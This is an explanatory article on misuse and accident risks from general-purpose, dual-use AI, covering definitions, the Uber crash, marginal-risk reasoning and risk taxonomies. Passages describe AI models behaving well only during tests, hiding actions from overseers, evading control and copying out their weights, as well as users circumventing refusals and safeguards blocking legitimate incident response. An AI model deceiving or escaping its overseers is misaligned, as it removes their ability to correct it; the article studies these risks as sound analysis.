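# Dual-use AI: how general-purpose systems raise the risks of misuse and accidents

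## What do misuse, accident, general-purpose and dual-use mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or finding a bug in a program. It can cause harm in two broad ways, which researchers call misuse and accidents. Misuse is when somebody uses AI to do harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write letters that talk pensioners out of their savings. An accident is harm that nobody wanted, such as when a programmer asks an AI coding tool to clear out old files and the tool deletes the customer records.

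A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, including some its makers never planned for. A dual-use technology can serve both good and bad ends. The leading AI systems of 2026 are both general-purpose and dual-use. The chatbot and the coding tool in these examples could easily be the same model with different interfaces.

### Misuse and accident

Misuse risk is the chance of harm from people deliberately using an AI system for unethical or harmful ends. This definition follows *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which treats malicious motives as the clearest case but allows for others. For example, an employer who secretly uses face recognition on staff to identify union organisers may sincerely believe he is protecting the firm, but it is still misuse if the spying is unethical.

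Accident risk is the chance that an AI system used for a harmless purpose causes harm by behaving in a way that its makers and users did not intend. The fraudster's case is not an accident, because the software works as the fraudster intends, writing fluent letters in the right tone, and the harm comes from the purpose.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could bring about catastrophe, uses "accidental" only for unintended harm, which a system may cause even while carrying out its task effectively. An accident in this sense requires neither bad luck nor a broken part. If the programmer told the coding tool to free as much disk space as possible, the tool could follow the instruction literally and delete the customer records. It could also understand what to delete but confuse two folders with similar names. Both deletions would be accidents, but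 a better instruction would have prevented only the first.

### Where the pair of terms comes from

The modern discussion of AI accidents goes back largely to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei, Olah and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to discuss problems that engineers could already study in ordinary machine learning, at a time when much of the public debate concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. They described an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results", and they sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

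A designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong goal. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase in its way, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls a negative side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera, which the paper calls reward hacking.

Even when the robot has the right goal, checking its work can take too much time to do often. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the whole office about every object on the floor, so it has to guess from a few answers. The robot can also learn badly. It may put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, or bring habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor, where they may not be.

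The 2016 definition is limited because it assumes a designer with a task in mind, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task and the user supplies one each time. The definition of accident risk above therefore refers to what both makers and users intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original problems to real cases, looking for difficulties that existing frameworks did not address well enough.

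*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the founding text on misuse. The paper has 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. It loosely defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and it judges harm from the victim's point of view. It covers attacks on computers, attacks in the physical world, and political abuses such as surveillance and disinformation. The paper explicitly distinguishes its subject, intentional harm, from the unintended harm covered by the earlier work in AI safety. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-authored both papers, so the split began more as a division of labour than as a quarrel.

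The terms were not yet used consistently. Brundage and colleagues described algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups worse than others, as an "unintentional" form of misuse. Under the definitions used here, unintended bias is an accident. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division into misuse and accidents a prevailing approach in the field, but objected that it left out structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors.

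### How one model comes to do many tasks

General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not plan for. Its opposite, narrow AI, does one job or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, gives chess programs and the ranking of search results as examples of narrow AI.

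Some general-purpose models are more general than others. The same review counts models that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, because a model trained on protein structures can also predict how proteins interact and help to design new molecules. Language models are much more general than these models, which are of no use for everyday tasks such as writing a letter. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) cites a market map that listed over 800 applications built on general-purpose models in July 2023, up from 300 that January.

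Engineers build a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units, that learns these abilities from examples. They do not program each ability separately. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Whenever the network makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely.

Most of the learning happens in pre-training, when developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. A language model typically learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. To do that well across much of the internet, it has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and how a bank writes to its customers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds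 of millions of dollars. Because of this cost, it makes sense to train one broad model and reuse it.

After the initial training, developers adapt the model. They train it further on examples from a particular field, such as medical scans, or reward it for answers that people prefer and for solutions that a computer can check. They can also train it to refuse harmful requests. Next, they combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block certain content, to make a system that people can use. In the review's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Other companies may then build their own products on top.

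A general-purpose model acquires most of its knowledge before anyone has decided what a particular product is for, which is why its makers cannot list everything it can do. A model that can imitate a bank's letters is useful to both the bank's staff and fraudsters.

### Agents and open-weight models

One variant of general-purpose AI that matters especially for risk is the agent, an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the system completes the task or stops without finishing it.

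An agent can therefore act before anyone has a chance to check its decision. If a chatbot suggests the wrong command for deleting files, the programmer may notice the mistake before typing it in, but an agent with access to the command line may already have run the command. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a system that only makes recommendations has relatively limited potential for harm, whereas one with direct control over the world can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct.

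An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. A company can instead restrict access by keeping a model to itself, offering it only through its own app, or letting outside programmers send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the usual sense, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code.

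Publishing a model's weights gives users control that the developer would otherwise keep. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and a user can retrain the model to undo its refusals. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and correct a fault for all of them at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

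### The two senses of dual use

In export law, "dual-use" items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civilian and military purposes. The European Union requires exporters to get permission before they ship certain dual-use items. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation, lists nuclear materials, lasers, navigation equipment, electronics and computers among the controlled categories. Unlisted items can also need permission if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

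The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, is based on the same idea. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says both regimes cover some software but exempt what is "generally available to the public". Such rules are hard to apply to a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

In research ethics, "dual-use" covers beneficial and harmful purposes of any kind. Knowledge of what makes a virus spread can help a vaccine maker or an attacker with no connection to any army. The Centre for Future Generations cites a US rule on pathogen research that covers dangers to public health, crops, animals and the environment as well as national security. Brundage and colleagues use both senses, describing AI as open to civilian and military uses and, "more broadly", to beneficial and harmful ends.

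From here on, "dual use" has this broader sense, except in discussions of export law. The narrower sense would exclude the fraudster, whose letters have no military value.

Almost everything is dual-use in the broad sense, even a kitchen knife. Brundage and colleagues conceded this when they wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". We therefore learn little from the label alone. How much it matters depends on which harmful use someone has in mind, how bad that use is, and how much the tool contributes to it.

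### Dual use without generality, and the reverse

A tool can be dual-use even if it does only one thing. A program that scans software for security flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

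A system can be general-purpose without being seriously dual-use, though examples are harder to find. A small model on a phone might translate menus, sort photographs and summarise meetings, but do none of these well enough to be of much help to a criminal. It could still translate a ransom note, so the difference is one of degree. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which may make a broadly capable model less useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

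Maham and Küspert call general-purpose models "inherently dual-use", which is fair for capable models, because a model that can write any letter can write a fraudulent one. But the two properties affect risk differently. Dual use matters for misuse because it concerns what an ability can be used for. Generality matters for accidents as well. The coding tool that wiped the customer records needed no harmful ability beyond deleting files. It failed because it was working in a setting that its makers had never examined.

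### The American definition of a dual-use foundation model

One legal definition combines the two properties. *Executive Order 14110*, on the safe development and use of AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model". "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model on which people build applications. Biden's successor rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the definition remains in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, under *dual-use foundation model*.

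To qualify, a model must have learned from broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the weights described above, plus some related numbers) and apply across a wide range of contexts. It generally learns by self-supervision, which means that it finds its own exercises in the data, as in guessing the next word, without human labels. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

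1. It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
3. It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse risks because a person wants the harm and the model helps. A model could also evade human control without being asked to, by hiding what it is doing from its supervisors. By the definitions above, that is an accident risk. The Centre for Future Generations summarises the order's concerns partly as "public influence and deception", which would make evasion of human control another kind of misuse. But the glossary's wording is about people losing oversight, so the American term "dual-use" covers more than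 good and bad uses.

NIST's definition also applies whether or not the developer has added safeguards. A model that refuses every request about nerve agents still counts if it has the underlying ability. This makes sense especially for open-weight models, because a user may be able to remove the refusals. But the definition's size and breadth conditions exclude narrow tools, so the toxicity program would probably fall outside it, however lethal its suggestions were.

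### From two terms to three categories

More recent classifications of the risks from general-purpose AI keep misuse, rename accidents and add systemic risks. Maham and Küspert divide the risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks, and place accidents under unreliability, along with discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks.

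Misuse includes fraud, fake sexual images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society, such as effects on jobs or a decline in people's ability to think and choose for themselves. These harms can occur even when every system works as intended and every user behaves decently. European law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean something closer to large-scale harm from the most capable models.

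"Malfunction" in this scheme means nearly the same as "accident" does here, since the review defines it as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Neither word fits misalignment well, in which an AI system pursues or knowingly does what its developer did not intend. A system that conceals its actions from its overseers is hardly broken in the usual sense, but it counts as an accident risk because its makers did not want the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also allow that a person could deliberately direct a system to escape control, in which case much the same outcome would count as misuse. They describe their categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

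## Is the line between misuse and accident sound?

The main reason to separate misuse from accidents is that they call for different remedies. Stopping the fraudster requires changing his motives or cutting off his access to the chatbot, while stopping a coding tool from deleting customer records requires changing how the tool behaves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that people also turned to different experts for the two problems. Those worried about misuse looked to other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, and discussed reviewing AI research before publication. Those worried about accidents looked to engineers, who could try to make a system interpretable, so that humans have some insight into its behaviour, and robust, so that it does not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

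The remedies for misuse and accidents overlap little. Checking customers' identities, for example, does not prevent a tool from confusing two folders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists identity checks, the disruption of malicious uses and stronger security as measures against intentional harm. For unintentional harm, it lists better accountability and analysis of past failures.

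### The last step in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain is often much longer, and people could intervene at many earlier points.

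They illustrated this with a disputed explanation of the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On this account, the railways helped bring about a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

AI could create similar pressure. If it helped one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

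Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this perspective structural and explain it by asking what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a malicious person behaving differently, someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer, and both expect the risk to fall a good deal. From a structural perspective, the risk would often hardly fall, because everyone else would still face the same pressures. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

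### The Uber crash

Their main AI example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had purposely turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Business Insider, citing employees and documents, also reported that the decision was partly meant to impress him with a ride in one of the cars.

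Nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a more complicated account. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, only as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

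Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. The company said the delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

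The car also had a factory-fitted emergency brake from Volvo, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed of impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo brake available while its own software drove, so the technical obstacles could be overcome.

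The investigation therefore shows that Zwetsloot and Dafoe were partly wrong. The car detected an object in good time but did not recognise it as a person about to cross its path, so the early criticism of its vision had some merit. The companies' stated reasons for limiting both brakes were technical, but they are compatible with the pressure that employees described, since braking hard for no reason would also make the car less likely to impress a chief executive.

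The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Streaming records showed a television show playing on her account throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine they are supposed to supervise, and it criticised Uber for not guarding against this.

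The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

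Structural risk means harm that changing one person or system would not have prevented. Strictly speaking, the crash was not an example, because a more attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and Volvo's brake might have too. But the risk of such a crash was more structural than the crash itself. Uber's test fleet had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and at the time of the crash each car had only one operator. If Uber had replaced this operator, another could easily have looked away on another night. The NTSB addressed none of its six recommendations to the operator. They went to the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber.

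### Does the word "accident" excuse negligence?

It may seem too kind to call a disaster an accident when a company knowingly accepted the danger. AI researcher David Krueger (2023) made this objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which is about how people discuss existential risk ("x-risk"), here chiefly the risk that AI causes human extinction. He argued that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants the disaster, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought the more likely culprits were ordinary, somewhat selfish people who would accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He therefore regards most existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change.

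Several readers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. Erich Grunewald pointed out that in aviation an accident is an unplanned and undesired loss, and that aircraft makers usually take the risk very seriously. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with very obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah observed that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

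The NTSB's work supports these replies. It published its findings on Uber as a "Highway Accident Report" and described the company's failings at length, although by law it does not assign fault. But Olivier Coutu, another reader, said that road-safety specialists were abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. A writer can address this by defining the word, as engineers do, instead of dropping it.

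Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to using "misuse" and "accident" as if every harm had to be one or the other. This objection is harder to answer. Seb Farquhar suggested that negligent but unintended events would fall between the two.

Byrnes thought that if an AI system killed everyone, there was a real and important difference between whether the people who turned it on wanted that or not. He needed words for this difference because newcomers often assumed he was talking about people who wanted it, even after he had repeatedly said otherwise. Yet he agreed with Krueger that misuse and accident do not cover everything. Two countries at war might each use AI as their generals wished and wipe out humanity in the crossfire, without any malfunction and perhaps without any villain.

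A reader, zeshen, defended the terms as a guide to remedies, using guns as an example. When someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, the answer may be better safety protocols. School shootings call for better laws and security, and wars for better international relations. Krueger allowed that the terms might help in some very limited contexts, but he could not recall finding the framing productive in writing. He worried that people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less cautious. The Uber case gives this worry some support, if the employees' account of the pressure on them is right.

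### Google DeepMind's four areas

In 2025, Rohin Shah was the lead author of a scheme that kept the question of intent but replaced the two categories with four. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent:

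- Misuse: a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

The scheme splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes because they need different remedies. An agent running a power grid might mistakenly overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Operators can prevent many such mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing the agent, introducing it in stages, and checking each action before it takes effect. A more capable agent with better information would also make fewer mistakes.

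A misaligned system may know that its developer would object to its goals, and so behave well only during tests. Passing a test is then weak evidence of safety, and greater capability may help the system deceive people. Shah and colleagues would try to train the system not to pursue such goals, but would also treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

The split between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for software to "know" something, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count a harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, and as a mistake if the cause lies in circumstances outside the system. A chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death when it has no information that the user is at a funeral. A program that rejects loan applicants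 because they belong to a minority is misaligned, although it has no plan to deceive anyone.

This definition groups simple bias with deliberate deception, which fits awkwardly with the idea of the AI as an adversary. It is also hard to apply, because someone may have to look inside a neural network to find out why it produced a harmful answer.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company, which would combine misalignment with misuse. They recommend combining the remedies in such cases. Their definition of misuse also leaves a gap. It requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it would exclude a government that built its own system to persecute dissidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition would include this as an unethical use.

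### Two questions instead of two categories

Much of the confusion comes from using one pair of words to answer two questions. One is whether the user intended harm. The other is whether the system did what its maker intended, in the sense of behaving as its maker designed it to behave. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | The system did what its maker intended | The system did not do what its maker intended |
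|---|---|---|
| The user intended harm | A chatbot with no safeguards against fraud writes a fraudster's letters | A fraudster tricks a chatbot into ignoring its training to refuse; thieves hijack Binance's AI tool |
| The user did not intend harm | A programmer carelessly names the wrong folder, and the coding tool deletes it; Uber's software holds off braking | The coding tool confuses two folders; Uber's software fails to recognise a pedestrian |

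The Uber crash appears twice because only part of what the software did was a failure. It mistook Herzberg for a vehicle, which was an error, but it withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design", as the NTSB put it.

Careless use fits the usual pair of terms worst. When the programmer names the wrong folder, nobody wants the harm, but the tool does exactly what it should. This is not an accident under the definition of accident risk used here, which concerns the system's behaviour, although most people would call it one. Better engineering could still help, for instance by making the tool ask for confirmation before deleting anything important. Byrnes's imaginary war also belongs with careless use if neither side is trying to wipe out humanity, although the remedy there would be political.

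Safeguards can change how we classify a case. A chatbot that writes a fraudster's letters is working as designed if its maker has not tried to prevent fraud, but it has failed if its maker trained it to refuse and the fraudster found a way around the refusal. Both cases are misuse, but in the second the maker also has a specific fault to correct.

The October 2026 theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, also raises the question of who counts as the user. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. They then used one of the exchange's internal AI tools to help take control of more systems, and stole $6.3 billion. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that US law enforcement agencies blamed North Korean hackers, but North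 Korea has denied it.

The thieves plainly intended harm, but the tool was not meant for them. Brundage and colleagues' 2018 definition of malicious use covers this case because it includes compromising someone else's AI system as well as deploying one's own. The table counts the tool as failing because an internal tool is not supposed to serve intruders. But the tool might equally have worked as designed, if it responded to the thieves as it would have to the employee whose computer they had taken over.

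Refusing to sell chatbot access to criminals would not have kept these thieves away from Binance's own tool. Correcting the tool's errors might not have helped either, because it may not have made any. Limiting what the tool could access might have reduced the damage, whether it was malfunctioning or following the wrong person's instructions. The same limit would help if an honest employee gave the tool a careless instruction.

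Chin takes the idea of separate questions further by making intent one of seven dimensions of risk. Others include whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether the harm comes from one agent or several. One earlier scheme that Chin surveys sorts risks by accountability and has a separate category for "willful indifference", which is close to what Krueger thought the usual division into misuse and accident hid.

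Asking about intent is still useful because malicious people adapt. A fraudster who meets a refusal can reword the request or try a different chatbot, while honest programmers won't look for new ways to make the coding tool fail once engineers stop it from confusing two folders. A safeguard that works well with honest users may therefore fail against the fraudster. The distinction between misuse and accident is much less useful for assigning responsibility or estimating how much each contributes to AI risk, because a single harm can involve a malicious person, a faulty system and a negligent company, and a change in any one of them might have prevented it.

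## Why does a general-purpose system widen the room for misuse?

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix the flaw or exploit it. AI companies that train this skill for honest customers can therefore make their models more useful to attackers without meaning to. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that developers have good commercial reasons to make models better at understanding and writing code, and that these skills carry over directly to finding and exploiting flaws.

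Developers can separate some dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that filtering hazardous material out of the training data does not have to make a model worse at unrelated tasks. This separation is harder in software security, because defenders and attackers want the same knowledge.

Every skill that a developer adds brings harmful uses of its own, and users can combine skills. A model that can only write can draft a fraudster's letter to a pensioner. If it can also imitate voices, the fraudster can follow the letter with a fake phone call from the pensioner's grandson, and if it can search the web, it may find the grandson's name. Ten skills make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs are harmless, but testers would struggle to check them all.

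### One system in place of a team

A serious cyberattack has many stages, such as choosing a target, finding a way in and moving through the victim's network. Murphy and Stone argue that before advanced AI, most of these stages needed skilled people, and that the shortage of them limited the number of attacks. There were always more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, partly because people with these skills could earn a comfortable, legal living in the software industry. Conti, a gang that extorted money by locking victims' files, had to advertise for staff with considerable training.

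A general-purpose model can do several of the jobs involved in an attack at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that AI could automate whole attacks that once required a team. The argument is weaker where an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. As Murphy and Stone note, someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, but making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory.

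Software is also much cheaper to copy than expertise. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, reports tests of AI models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and the network had no active defenders. Even so, an attacker can afford many failed runs at these prices.

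### What the supplier cannot see or undo

The supplier of a chatbot sees mainly text, and a request to find flaws in a program may read the same whether it comes from a security engineer or a thief. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that using a closed model to find flaws is not necessarily misuse, so a supplier that monitors this use must still tell legitimate requests from malicious ones, which is hard.

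Safeguards can do harm by blocking legitimate work as well as by allowing misuse. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another US AI company. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the suppliers could not tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

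A supplier that releases a model's weights openly cannot see users' requests or withdraw the model. Even limits on who may have the weights are hard to enforce, as Kapoor and colleagues illustrate with Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Tse and colleagues add that not all users need to be skilled, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

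### A simple model of expected harm

These mechanisms affect different parts of a simple sum:

expected harmful successes = number of users × share with serious harmful intent × chance that each of those people succeeds

Suppose that a system has a billion users and that one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, seriously intends harm. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, we should expect one to succeed. If the system raises that chance to 0.4%, the expected number rises to four. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system can be harmless in the hands of 999,999 users in a million and still add substantially to the harm done.

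A hypothetical five-step attack shows why generality matters. Suppose an attacker must complete every step, and success at one step does not affect the chances at the next. A narrow tool might help with one step, while a general-purpose system might help a little with each.

| Invented case, with 1,000 attackers | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
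| No AI help | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,024 | About 1 |
| A narrow tool helps with one step | 1 in 3 at one step, 1 in 4 at the others | 1 in 768 | About 1.3 |
| A general-purpose system helps with every step | 1 in 3 | 1 in 243 | About 4 |

Raising the chance of success at a single step from one in four to one in three is a modest improvement that a small experiment could easily miss. The same improvement at each of five steps quadruples the number of successes. But if one step were nearly impossible without a laboratory or a rare material, help with the other four would make little difference.

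The model leaves out several factors. Attackers adapt and try again, and someone with a 0.4% chance of success per attempt has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The share of people with harmful intent may also grow as attacks become cheaper. Murphy and Stone argue that criminals currently ignore many poorly protected companies because an attack would cost more than it earned. But defenders can use AI too, and a bank with a better fraud filter lowers every fraudster's chance of success.

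The sum also counts every successful misuse equally, although an epidemic does far more harm than the swindling of a pensioner. Multiplying each kind of success by the damage it does would correct this, but the answer could then depend mostly on the rarest and worst cases, for which we have the least evidence.

### Marginal risk

How much a model contributes to the rise from one success to four depends on what attackers could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. If those tools give attackers the 0.1% chance, the model is responsible for three of the four successes. If the tools already give them a 0.4% chance, it is responsible for none.

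Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison the centre of their 2024 paper. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which those models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, for example, but that alone adds little if the information is already online. They ask anyone who claims that open models increase a risk to work through six steps:

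1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left this analysis incomplete. They tried the method on two threats, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers had long had programs for this purpose, defenders could use the same programs first, and no criminal was known to have succeeded with an open model.

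For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users could now adapt an open model to depict a specific person and share the adapted model with people who had no skill. The software could run on a phone, and its images had already harmed people.

The first judgement depended on when it was made, because Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By April 2026, AISI was recording some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The method still works, but someone has to repeat it for each generation of models.

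*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A model that quadruples a tiny risk may therefore do less harm than one that makes a common crime 10% more frequent.

### How small increases add up

The most serious difficulty is that the baseline can move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines for judging a new model: a world without modern AI, and the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In another invented case, if ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the one before, none looks alarming, but together they roughly quadruple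 the attacker's chance of success.

Some risk analysts avoid this by using a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice to estimate how likely each part of a harmful scenario would be without language models, then estimates what the models add.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six leading companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to weaken some safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. They reasoned that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another.

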